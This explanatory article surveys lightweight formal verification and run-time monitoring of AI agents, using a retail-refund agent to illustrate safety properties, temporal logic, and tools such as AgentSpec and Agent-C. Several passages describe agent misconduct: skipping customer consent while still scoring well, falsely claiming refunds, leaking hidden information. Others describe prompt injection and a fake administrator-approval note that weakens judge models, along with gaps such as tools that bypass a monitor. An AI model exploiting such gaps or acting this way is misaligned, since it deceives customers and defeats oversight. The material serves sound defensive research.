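# Lightweight formal verification of AI agents: which safety properties can be checked in practice

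## What does it mean to verify an AI agent?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with the help of software, to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have applied it to compilers, operating systems and cryptographic libraries. An AI agent is a system in which a trained model chooses actions over many steps, such as a language model that handles returns for an online shop or a neural network that steers a drone. Nobody can currently prove that such a system always behaves well. Lightweight formal verification instead uses automatic tools to check a few safety requirements that can be written down exactly, such as "no refund without the customer's consent". Most of the guarantees it can offer today cover the software and rules around the model, not the model itself.

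### An agent at work

In *FM Meets AI*, Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz describe an AI agent as a large language model in a feedback loop with tools. The agent observes a message or the result of its last action, chooses what to do next, acts, and then repeats the loop.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language-model agents in a simulated online shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change the shop's database. The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests with a tool name and arguments. Suppose a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04. The agent looks up the customer's account by name and postcode, then fetches the order and sees that it has arrived. It describes the return and asks the customer to confirm. Once the customer agrees, the agent calls the tool `return_delivered_order_items` with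 the order number, the item number and the card to refund. A trace is the recorded sequence of these actions, with their results and the relevant state of the database.

The shop also has a rule set (often called a "policy") of written rules that allow or deny the agent's actions. The agent must confirm the customer's identity, even if the customer supplies an account number unprompted. It must list the details of any return, exchange or cancellation and get an explicit yes. A refund for a returned item must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card.

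Yao and colleagues built some of the shop's rules into the tools, which return an error if, for example, a payment method does not belong to the customer. They left the agent to follow others, including the consent rule. Their scoring compares the final database with the correct one and checks the agent's replies for the required information. An agent could skip the request for consent and still receive full marks, as they note, and only the trace would show the violation.

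### Specifications and safety properties

Before a machine can check a rule, someone has to restate it in a formal language. The result is a specification. The usual language for agents is temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, surveyed 38 studies and found some form of it in 13. One of their examples is

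G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access)

where G means "at every step", so the formula forbids access to data at any step where nobody has authenticated. The shop's consent rule takes the same shape: G(return ⇒ confirmed), where "confirmed" is true once the customer has agreed to this particular return.

Both formulas express safety properties, which say that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the idea exact. They treat an execution σ as a sequence of states and a property P as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside P, there is a step i after which no continuation β can bring it back:

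σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ is the first i states of σ. This means that the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can repair it. The sequence of states up to and including that point is usually called a "bad prefix". In the shop, a bad prefix ends with the return call that the customer never approved.

"The customer eventually receives the refund" is a different kind of requirement, which Alpern and Schneider class as liveness. However long the customer has waited, the refund might still arrive, so no finite trace can show that the requirement was violated. This is why work on agents relies so heavily on safety properties. A program that watches the trace can recognise every violation of a safety property when it occurs, or one step earlier, when the agent proposes the offending call. Access rules and required orderings of actions are easy to express as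 safety properties, but "be helpful" is not.

### What a proof adds to testing

A language model usually samples its output, so the same request can lead to different traces. Yao and colleagues ran each task repeatedly for this reason. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight attempts. Those scores are from an early generation of agents, but a test still covers only the runs that the testers happened to try.

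A proof covers every case of a mathematical model. A very small model of the shop might track one order's status (pending, processed, delivered or cancelled), whether the customer has authenticated, and whether the customer has consented. This model has 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states, and a program can examine all of them, including combinations that a tester might not think of. The conclusion holds only for what the model describes. Because this model contains a single order, a proof about it would miss an agent that obtained consent for one order and returned another.

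*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper example. It examines OSS-Verify, a project of Anthropic and its partner Theorem, which takes the small test programs that open-source developers already maintain and proves that each one never crashes on any input below 64 megabytes. Lim and colleagues built a library whose test program opens a stream of data, reads from it once and closes it. OSS-Verify can prove that this test program never crashes. But another program that legitimately reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream will read 16 bytes past the end, which is a serious memory error. The proof is correct, but it covers only the test program, which reads once.

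A checker is sound if it never passes a violation of the stated property, given its assumptions. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. For example, a program that refuses every return is sound for the consent rule but useless to the shop. The trusted base is the set of components that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For OSS-Verify, Lim and colleagues include the statement of the theorem, the formal models of the processor and operating system, and the proof checker together with the machine it runs on. With these trusted, the proofs, each around 600,000 lines long, need essentially no human review. For a guarantee about the retail agent, the trusted base would include the code that records a customer's consent.

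### The basic methods

Model checking, which dates from 1981, automatically explores all states of a mathematical model to see whether a property holds. Its most useful feature, described in Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis's *Turing Lecture*, is that when the property fails, it produces a counterexample, an execution that shows the source of the problem. The language model is far too large to include in such a model. Engineers can replace it with a component that may pick any available tool at any step, so the result does not depend on which tools the language model would pick. For the retail agent, a model checker can establish that no path through the shop's workflow reaches "return requested" without consent.

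An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula over numbers, strings and other data. De Moura and Bjørner's *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* lists software verification, scheduling and planning among the uses. In verification, the engineer typically uses the solver to look for a violation, such as a return that the shop's rules allow but whose refund goes neither to the original payment method nor to a gift card. If no such return exists, the rules are safe in this respect for every order and every amount. If one does, the solver supplies the values that produce it. Many automatic program verifiers use SMT solvers internally, and Beyer and colleagues have given coding agents access to a catalogue of more than 60 verifiers.

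Proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), check every step of a mathematical proof written by a person or an AI system. They can handle claims that automatic search can't settle, such as those about sequences of unlimited length. In the shop, someone could use one to prove that the code enforcing the consent rule works for any number of tool calls in any order. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an article from the software research company Galois, calls proof assistants the most powerful and trustworthy formal tools, but adds that even experts find the proofs slow and error-prone to write. AI is removing much of that labour. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a general-purpose coding agent proved every lemma the researchers set it from an expert-grade Coq library, with no help from a Coq specialist.

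A run-time monitor is a program outside the model that, while the agent runs, checks each proposed action against the specification and can block it. The retail agent's monitor would block a return call until the trace contains the customer's yes. A monitor needs no model of everything the agent might do, because it checks only the actions the agent proposes. However, as Dantas and colleagues point out, it cannot check actions the agent has yet to generate. It can therefore block a bad step without determining whether the agent has any acceptable way to finish the job.

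### What "lightweight" means

The term "lightweight" goes back to 1996, when Jackson and Wing argued in *Lightweight formal methods* that their field's methods had become too expensive for everyday software development. A proof usually cost ten times as much as the specification, which was itself often beyond a project's budget. They proposed applying the methods only partially, in four respects.

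Partiality in language means limiting what a specification language can express so that tools can analyse specifications automatically. Partiality in modelling means describing only the parts of a system whose risks justify the effort. For the shop, these might be orders, consents and refunds, but not the wording of the agent's replies. Partial analysis means accepting a search that finds errors reliably even if it cannot prove their absence. Jackson and Wing expected the objection that this reduces verification to testing. They answered that testing tries a tiny proportion of cases, so a model checker that exhausts an enormous number of states finds far more of the bugs. Partiality in composition means combining several incomplete specifications, such as one for refunds and another for privacy. Jackson and Wing admitted that nobody understood well how to do this.

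A full functional proof, by contrast, shows that a program does everything its specification requires. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, according to Lim and colleagues.

Jackson and Wing were willing to give up proofs to catch design errors early. A refund monitor has a different purpose, and a single missed violation can cost real money. Its builders therefore have reason to insist on soundness for the few properties they check and to put less effort into everything else.

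AI-written proofs weaken one argument for this restraint, that proofs take too much work, but someone still has to write the specification. OSS-Verify's agents produced proofs for 239 test programs across 123 libraries, and Lim and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove to what to prove. The problem is worse for agents than for libraries, because a full specification of the retail agent would have to define good service to every customer in every conversation, and nobody has such a definition.

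### The network, the rules and the run

People who call an AI agent "verified" may be referring to its neural network, the rules and software around the network, or a single run.

Researchers can prove properties of neural networks, but only at limited scale. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. A typical task is to prove that no small change to an image alters the network's label for it. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, have only about 70,000 parameters because their designers cut the number of layers to make verification feasible. Even a successful proof often assumes exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers when they run a network, and in borderline cases the difference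 can change the verdict.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes a further difficulty with language models. If the claim must hold for every text of up to n tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), the number of cases grows as the vocabulary size to the power n. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and texts of only ten tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ cases. A sound verifier that can only query the model would have to try them all in the worst case. Methods that examine the inside of the network can avoid this in principle, but their results so far are narrow. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a verified account of one behaviour, closing quotation marks, at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The account covers a declared set of inputs, and the researchers found a counterexample outside that set. They also verified an object they had constructed,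 not the original model's own mechanism. Some agents trained by reinforcement learning contain networks small enough for more ambitious claims.

The rules and software around the model are much easier to verify because they are ordinary programs and logical formulas. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) does not try to verify the language model and treats it as an adversary that may request anything. The goal is to prove that the operator declared in advance every capability that appears in the trace, including those in requests the software refused. A major advantage of this approach is that it still works if the model is replaced. Its one structural assumption about the language model's side is that the software intercepts every tool call before it reaches the systems that carry it out.

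Checks on a single run examine its trace, either during the run or after it ends. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a language model translates the user's intent into a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and extracts simple facts from what the agent did. The SMT solver Z3 then decides whether those facts satisfy the specification. The solver's step is rigorous, but its verdict depends on the language model translating the intent and extracting the facts correctly, so that model is part of the trusted base.

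A guarantee about one of these objects does not cover the others. A network can provably tolerate small changes to its input while the agent's refund code charges the wrong card. The shop's rule set can have no gaps and still fail to protect customers if one tool can reach the database without passing through the monitor, or if the software records consent that the customer never gave. A trace with no violations for Mei Davis does not guarantee the same for the next customer, because the language model will sample its choices again.

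## Which safety properties can be stated precisely enough to check?

A machine can check a safety property only if someone can define the bad event in terms of what the machine observes. A shop that records consent can check "no refund without consent", but it can't check "treat customers fairly" because its records don't show whether the treatment was fair. A useful way to sort properties is therefore by what the checker must observe, which ranges from one tool call to the whole workflow.

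### Six kinds of checkable property

The simplest properties concern a single action: which tool the agent may call, which folder it may write to or which host it may contact. For example,

G(write(p) ⇒ p ∈ Workspace)

means that whenever the agent writes to a path p, that path lies in its workspace. The monitor needs only the tool call, but it must work out where the path really leads. The path `/workspace/../etc/passwd` starts with the permitted folder's name and points outside it.

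Rules about order require the trace so far. The operator O ("once") is true if something holds now or held at an earlier step, so

G(access ⇒ O auth)

means that the agent reads customer data only after somebody has authenticated. A rule can also make one event forbid another from then on, as in G(FileRead ⇒ G ¬Send), "no sending after reading a file". Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), uses this example and shows that a monitor for it needs only two states, one for before the first file read and one for after. The difficulty is that "Send" has to cover every way of sending a message. An agent with a command line can send data by email, by web request or by pushing code to a public repository. *VIGIL* (2026) applies temporal rules to agent skills, which are packaged sets of tools, and turns each enforcement decision into one SMT query over the trace.

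Limits on spending or on the number of messages require arithmetic. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant that may transfer at most c to any one recipient per day:

G(transfer(k, v) ⇒ spent(k, today) + v ≤ c)

Here k is the recipient, v is the amount, and spent(k, today) is the total already sent to k that day. The monitor keeps a counter for each recipient and day, and it needs a clock that the agent cannot influence. Basic temporal logic has no variables for recipients or amounts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore uses MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, which adds such variables and time limits.

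Checking calls one at a time misses violations that build up across several calls. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which each disclosure was acceptable on its own but the total could exceed what the user had consented to. The agent exceeded that consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the user's stated purpose made almost no difference, and violations still occurred in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that tracked cumulative disclosure prevented every violation and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs.

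Some rules depend on facts stored outside the conversation. The shop's refund rule becomes

G(refund(o, m) ⇒ m = paid_with(o) ∨ gift_card(m))

where ∨ means "or". Any refund for order o must go to the method m that paid for it, or to one of the customer's existing gift cards. The monitor has to look up the order, so the guarantee assumes that the shop's database is correct. It is easy to write a rule of this kind about the agent's diligence instead of the facts. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a system that guides agents through a graph of a company's rules, requires each gate to test whether the permitting condition holds, never whether the agent has checked it. "Has the agent checked eligibility?" becomes true even when the check finds that the order is ineligible.

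Data-flow rules limit where information may go. If data carries information-flow labels, then

G(send(d, r) ∧ secret(d) ⇒ r ∈ Cleared)

means that whenever the agent sends data d to a recipient r and d has the label "secret", r has clearance to receive it. In *Tether* (2026), a Lean proof covers seven safety properties, including one that keeps secret data out of the agent's context (the text that the model reads). The proof holds for every finite sequence of actions that a 24-rule rule set allows. It concerns the rule set and a mathematical model of the actions, so it would not help if a real tool returned a secret without its label.

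Engineers can check the structure of a workflow before the agent runs. This requires operators for branching: A means "on all paths" and E means "on some path". With U for "until",

¬E[¬approved U pay]

means that no path reaches a payment without a human approval before it. *Agentproof* (2026) checks workflow graphs extracted from agent frameworks. Its guarantee covers the graph, and it recognises human-review steps partly by their names. A step called "human_review" that approves everything automatically could therefore pass. Agentproof also explores paths that the agent might never take, which can produce false alarms, and its results lapse if the framework changes the graph during a run.

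### What a monitor can enforce

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, P might be the property that every approved return leads to a refund, always to the original card. The safety part forbids refunds to any other card, and the liveness part requires the refund to arrive eventually. In general, the safety part P̄ contains every trace whose prefixes can all be extended to traces in P. The liveness part L contains P and every trace outside P̄, so L ∩ P̄ = P.

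An engineer can give the safety part of a requirement to a monitor, but the liveness part needs something else, such as a proof about the workflow or an audit. Dantas and colleagues interpret temporal formulas over finite traces because an agent's plan is finite. Whether something "eventually" happens then has a definite answer once the run ends. An audit at that point can report that a required refund never came, but it is too late to prevent the violation.

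Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by observing each step and terminating the run when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has to decide whether a run breaks the rule from that run alone. It has to reject a run whose steps so far break the rule, even if later steps could repair it, because the run might stop there. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. In one of Schneider's examples, a seller who has taken a payment may do nothing except provide the service. A monitor can enforce that rule, but it can't make the seller provide the service, because the seller can simply stop.

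Some safety properties also cannot be enforced by a monitor. "No customer waits more than 60 seconds for a reply" is a safety property, since the violation occurs at a definite moment, when the wait passes 60 seconds. A monitor cannot enforce it, because the customer keeps waiting after the agent is stopped. Schneider notes that a limit counted in execution steps is enforceable, because terminating the run stops the count.

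Several monitors running together enforce all their rules at once, so the shop can write its refund and privacy rules separately. When a monitor cannot enforce a rule, it can enforce a stricter one instead. The stricter rule blocks some actions that the original rule allows, and in the extreme case it forbids everything.

Ray adapts this theory to a monitor that blocks a tool call and lets the agent continue. The monitor must be sound and transparent, meaning that it never blocks or alters an action in a compliant run. A monitor can be both if and only if the rule is a safety property that some run satisfies and the monitor has enough memory and information to recognise every acceptable prefix. It then tracks the current prefix and blocks exactly the calls that would make it unacceptable.

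The property "every payment is eventually confirmed" fails this test. If the monitor allows the payment, it cannot take the money back when no confirmation follows, and if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with a run in which confirmation would have come. A more powerful monitor could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived. Engineers can sometimes get the same effect by redesigning the tool to reserve the money first and transfer it only on confirmation.

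Ray's result assumes that the monitor receives correct answers to questions such as "is this recipient approved?". The rules must also be limited in what they can express. An algorithm can determine whether a rule ever forbids anything for a class of rules that includes spending caps, authentication before access and no sending after revocation. But if rules can use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero, no algorithm can determine this for every rule.

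### Properties that compare several runs

Some requirements apply to the set of all traces a system might produce, rather than to each trace separately. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call these requirements hyperproperties and give the example "the mean response time over all executions is less than one second". One slow run does not violate it if the other runs are fast enough. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of traces.

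Many confidentiality requirements are hyperproperties. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the calendar shows the same free slots, but the busy slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are acceptable individually. Together they reveal that the hidden reason affected the answer. The requirement is that for any two runs t and t′,

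request(t) = request(t′) ∧ free(t) = free(t′) ⇒ offer(t) = offer(t′)

In other words, if the request and the free slots are the same, the offers must be the same.

No single trace can violate this formula, because a trace always agrees with itself. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never blocks a compliant run will therefore detect no violations, however capable its model is. Information-flow labels also miss this example, because the assistant never copies the secret reason into its message.

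Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges on examples of this kind. When the models judged one action at a time, eight never blocked the violation in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked it in three, close to its rate on a harmless control. When given both runs, eight models detected all 30 violations and the ninth detected 17. For most of the models, the result depended on the information they had. However, an agent that samples its output may give different answers across runs even without a violation, so detecting violations by comparing runs requires statistics.

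Preventing a leak can be simpler than detecting one. If the software gives the component that writes the reply only the list of free slots, the reply cannot depend on why the other slots are taken. This requires an extra execution, and the reply cannot use the hidden context even when it would help.

### Thirty properties for agents that delegate

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) contains a more systematic list. Sixteen properties apply to a "host agent", which divides a user's request into sub-tasks and delegates them to other agents and tools. Another 14 describe the life of one sub-task, from creation to completion, error or cancellation. In the formulas, F means "eventually", X means "at the next step", and AG means "at every step on every path".

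They label ten of the thirty as safety properties, and a monitor could enforce all ten if it observed the relevant state. Five concern the host agent. For example, it may call only validated outside agents and tools, and it may start a sub-task only when the sub-tasks it depends on are complete. The other five restrict changes of state. For instance, a sub-task can become "completed" only from "in progress", and one that enters "error" stays there.

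Three more properties, called transition constraints, are also safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense. One requires a failed sub-task with no fallback to move next to a retry, an error or a cancellation. A monitor can't force a permitted move, but it can block any other move and terminate the run if no permitted move follows.

A monitor that only blocks actions cannot enforce the other 17 properties. Fifteen of these require something to happen eventually, such as AG(request ⇒ AF response), "every request eventually receives a response". A model checker could verify this for a model of the workflow if the model assumes that outside services answer. A timeout that returns an error message when an outside agent doesn't reply can ensure that every call to the agent gets some response, but it does so by adding an event, which a blocking monitor cannot do.

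The last two are reachability properties. One of them, EF response, means that some path leads to a response. A monitor cannot enforce it because it concerns runs that might never take place. The accompanying English description requires that a response is "always" possible, which is a stronger property and would be written AG EF response.

Even an enforceable property can require less than it appears to. One allows the host agent to reply to the user only after it has invoked every sub-task, but does not require the sub-tasks to have finished or succeeded. Allegrini and colleagues also assume that the component that validates outside agents works correctly, and they leave deriving models from real code to future work. Their formulas are a useful checklist for designers but do not yet guarantee anything about a running system.

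### Honesty, intent and harm

People also want agents to be honest, to do what the user meant and to avoid hurting anyone. None of these is an event in a trace, so a checker has to check an observable proxy for each.

For honesty, a reasonable stand-in is that the agent reports success only when the tool succeeded:

G(claims_refund(o) ⇒ O refund_succeeded(o))

A rule that checks refund claims against the refund tool's output would catch an agent that tells a customer her refund has gone through when the tool returned an error. It would not catch an agent that falsely tells her the shop offers no exchanges, unless someone had also written a rule about exchanges. It would also miss a reply that misleads her by omission. Software must first extract the claim from the agent's prose, and may misread it.

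A deeper problem is that honesty concerns what the speaker believes. An agent that unknowingly repeats a database error is honest but wrong, and the stand-in cannot distinguish this from lying. Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, lists knowledge among the concepts that cannot be judged from individual executions. In the standard logical account, an agent knows something only if it is true in every run that the agent cannot distinguish from the current one. A trace cannot show whether this account captures what a language model believes.

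Allegrini and colleagues use a recorded result as a proxy for the user's intent. One of their properties requires the host agent to eventually resolve the intent of every request, but an agent that confidently misreads a request still satisfies it. A more concrete proxy is a limit on scope, such as allowing the agent to message only people the user named. This blocks messages to anyone else, but the agent could still send a named person the wrong message.

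Another stand-in is the source of an instruction. Ray built 123 pairs of identically worded tool calls, with the instruction coming from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A 7-billion-parameter judge model rated the unauthorised version as riskier about 97% of the time, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter judge scored 56%, barely better than guessing. Recording the source directly in software would avoid this guesswork, although the record would not show whether the user's own request was wise or well meant.

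The agent's own intent is even harder to check. In the calendar example, the different offers could result from a harmless tie-break, a deliberate leak or an instruction planted by an attacker. Pandey and colleagues point out that a guard that checks actions one at a time cannot distinguish these causes.

Detecting harmful content requires judging what the text means. One of Ray's rules forbids emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A checker can look up the recipient in the list, but it can't recognise personal data with a simple lookup. For example, a pattern that matches 16-digit card numbers misses the same number written in words.

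A formula that contains "harmful" is only as reliable as the component that decides what counts as harmful. Language models can judge meaning, but with substantial error rates. Ray tested 23 of them on a related task, separating 35 attackers' instructions from 97 ordinary ones. The chance that a judge rated a random attack as riskier than a random ordinary instruction ranged from 66% to 86%. When Ray set the thresholds to miss at most 5% of attacks, every judge had to block everything, partly because few attacks were available for setting the thresholds. With a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78% of the ordinary instructions. Adding a short note that claimed an administrator's approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. These judges saw the instructions without context, so they might do better in deployment.

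"No harm to people" combines all these difficulties. A warehouse robot's designers might use

G(person_near ⇒ speed ≤ v_max)

which a monitor can enforce exactly, given a working sensor. The rule misses a person whom the sensor fails to detect, as well as a pallet left in front of a fire exit. For a pharmacy agent, a cap on each dose would stop a gross overdose but not a normal dose of a drug to which the patient is allergic. Designers can add rules for hazards they think of, and should, but the list has no natural end.

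An agent can also harm people by doing nothing, for example by failing to order a medicine in time. Blocking more actions makes that worse. On a common view, harming someone means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Judging this requires comparing the actual run with one that never happened, and the consequences often appear long after the trace ends.

| Property | What the checker must observe | Suitable method | Strength of guarantee |
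|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tool, path or host | The proposed tool call | Monitor | Blocks every violation, if every call passes through the monitor and it resolves names correctly |
| Required order of actions | The trace so far | Monitor; model checking of the workflow | As above, if the trace records the relevant events correctly |
| Spending or rate limit | Running totals and a trusted clock | Monitor with counters | As above, if the totals include every route for spending or sending |
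| Refund to the original payment method | The shop's current records | Monitor with database access; SMT solver for the rule set | Exact, if the records are correct |
| No copying of secrets to outsiders | Labels on data | Label tracking; proof about the rule set | Sound for correctly labelled copies; misses influence without copying |
| Human approval on every path | The workflow graph | Model checking | Covers every path in the graph, but not the quality of the approval |
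| Refund eventually arrives | The completed run, or a model of the workflow | Audit; model checking | An audit detects failure too late; a proof depends on assumptions about outside services |
| Reply independent of a hidden reason | Several runs | Comparison of runs; withholding the hidden data | Statistical for agents that sample; strong if the reply-writing component never receives the data |
| Honesty (stand-in: claims match tool results) | Replies and tool results | Claim extraction plus a monitor | Covers listed claims only, and depends on the extraction |
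| User's intent (stand-in: scope or source of instructions) | The request, the source of each instruction and the tool calls | Monitor | Exact for the recorded scope or source; says little about what the user meant |
| Harmful content (stand-in: a judge's score) | The text and its context | Pattern match or language-model judge | A measured error rate, which attackers can raise |
| No harm to people (stand-in: listed hazards) | Sensors or records for each hazard | Monitor for each hazard | Covers listed hazards only, if the sensors and records are correct |

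## How are an agent's actions checked while it runs?

A language-model agent can change files, databases and account balances only by calling tools. A monitor between the model and its tools can therefore check each call before it takes effect. The resulting guarantee covers the sequence of calls that ran, whichever model proposed them. It does not cover the agent's messages to a customer unless the software also treats messages as tool calls.

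### One check, step by step

Without a monitor, the software around the model executes each tool call as soon as the model has written it. With a monitor, it does this instead:

1. It holds the proposed call, including its arguments.
2. It appends the call to a copy of the trace and looks up any facts that the rules mention, such as who placed an order.
3. It evaluates the rules on this extended trace.
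4. If they all hold, it executes the call and records the result. If not, it can stop the run, ask a person to decide, or tell the model which rule failed and request another action.

Suppose the retail agent proposes Mei Davis's return without asking her first. The monitor blocks the call because the trace contains no record of her consent. Once Mei agrees and the software records her answer, the same call passes. A filter that checked only the call could not distinguish the two attempts.

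At step 3 the tool has not yet run, so a monitor can check a rule about its result only afterwards, when it is too late to prevent the action. The system in *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) still checks results. It aborts the run if a result contradicts the tool's documented behaviour, because its other checks rely on that documentation.

Monitors differ mainly in how they carry out step 3. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, compile each rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as events arrive. The monitor stores the current state, so it need not reread the trace at every call. A fixed number of states cannot record which customer owns each of an unlimited number of orders, so their system stores such values and running counts separately. The monitor treats a required follow-up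 as missing only when the session ends.

### Why checking each step is enough

For safety properties, checking one call at a time protects the whole run. Let τₙ be the trace after n calls have run, and let P be the safety property that the monitor checks. A short induction on n shows that τₙ never contains a bad prefix of P.

The empty trace τ₀ contains no bad prefix, provided the rules do not contradict one another. Suppose τₙ contains none and the model proposes a call a. If the check fails, a does not run and the trace is still τₙ. If the check succeeds, the trace becomes τₙa, which the monitor has just tested. By induction, the trace contains no bad prefix after any step. Since any violation of a safety property shows in some finite prefix, the whole run satisfies P, however long it lasts.

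This argument doesn't depend on how the model chose the call, so its conclusion holds even if the model misinterpreted the customer's request or read instructions that an attacker had planted in a web page.

The argument holds only if every call passes through the monitor, the monitor evaluates the rules correctly on an accurate trace, and the facts it looks up stay true until the call runs. If a monitor approves two $80 refunds at the same moment, each against a remaining limit of $100, the shop pays out $160. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that no other process changes the tools' data during a run. A real shop has staff and other agents working on the same database, so its engineers would have to lock the record or combine the check and the action in one transaction.

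### AgentSpec: triggers, conditions and responses

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe an early and widely cited monitor for language-model agents. Their example is a user who asks an assistant to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but the user might also have a new colleague called Bob. The rule is:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
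end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a proposed transfer. A change in the environment or the end of the task can also be a trigger. The check is a list of conditions, each an ordinary Python function that returns true or false. If all of them return true, the monitor carries out the response. It can stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action, or have the language model re-examine its plan and propose a correction.

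These responses differ in how reliably they prevent a violation. Stopping the agent always prevents the call, while asking the user leaves the decision to someone who may approve a mistake. Self-examination returns the decision to the model whose plan broke the rule. The induction argument holds only if the corrected action is also checked, which AgentSpec's formal semantics does not explicitly require.

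Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three domains. In the first, an agent that writes and runs code received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. It tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, but the code there turned out not to contain the requested flaw. Without those categories, the rules caught 91% of attempts. They caught only 3 of 25 attempts to run code that leaks information through side channels, such as its running time. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

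In the second domain, an agent controlled a robot arm and received instructions such as to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The hazardous tasks fell into ten categories, and without rules the agent completed up to 79% of the tasks in a category. With rules, it completed none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the third domain, driving with Baidu's Apollo software, six rules kept the vehicle within the law in every run of eight scenarios that had previously led to violations.

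The checks were fast. Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average, and evaluating its conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot. By comparison, the code agent took 25.4 seconds per task and the robot took 9.82 seconds. Asking a person or a language model takes far longer than these checks.

These results show that people can write effective rules for hazards they already know. The researchers wrote the code rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, and took the driving rules from the project that supplied the scenarios. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, its rules caught 87% of risky programs the model had not seen and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some of its rules were too broad. For example, a rule against dangerous pouring banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

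A survey by Dantas and colleagues, based on a literature search in May 2026, placed AgentSpec in a group of studies with clear methods but no independent replication. Other groups have since run it on their own tasks. He and colleagues tested it with four models on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On airline tasks, 62% to 86% of runs with AgentSpec followed all the rules, compared with 58% to 82% without any guard. On retail tasks it made almost no difference, with 85% to 91% of runs following all the rules with AgentSpec and 86% to 90% without a guard. The test did not repeat the original experiments, and it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from AgentSpec and how much from the rules written for it.

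### Agent-C: rules that link several calls

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C for rules that relate one tool call to another. Its language has four main predicates, shown here with examples from their paper:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before(read(f₁), true, open(f₂), f₁ = f₂) | Whenever the agent reads a file, it has opened the same file earlier |
| After(open(f₁), true, close(f₂), f₁ = f₂) | Whenever the agent opens a file, it closes the same file later |
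| Forall(rm(p), p ≠ "/root") | The agent never deletes the path /root |
| Exists(create(r), r = "456") | At some point the agent creates resource 456 |

The condition "true" in the first two rules makes them apply to every read or every open. A narrower condition would limit the rule to some calls. A fifth predicate, Seq, requires two calls to occur in a given order. Conditions can refer to a call's arguments, the outputs of earlier calls, and facts that Agent-C looks up in the tools' data with read-only functions.

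Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic, with t standing for a position in the trace. Before(P, φ₁, Q, φ₂) becomes

∀t [ tool(t) = P ∧ φ₁ ⇒ ∃t′ < t ( tool(t′) = Q ∧ φ₂ ) ]

For every call to P that meets condition φ₁, there is an earlier call to Q that meets condition φ₂. For After, t′ > t replaces t′ < t, so the call to Q comes later.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C encodes the extended trace as a formula, combines it with the rules and passes both to the SMT solver Z3. Z3 checks whether any finite continuation of the trace would satisfy all the rules. If a Before rule has failed, none can, because later calls cannot change the past. The agent can still satisfy a pending After rule by closing the file, so Agent-C lets the run continue and tests the rule again when the agent tries to finish. Agent-C executes a call only if the solver finds that a continuation exists.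 If the solver reaches its two-minute limit without a result, Agent-C rejects the call, so a timeout can cause a false block (the blocking of a harmless action) but not a missed violation.

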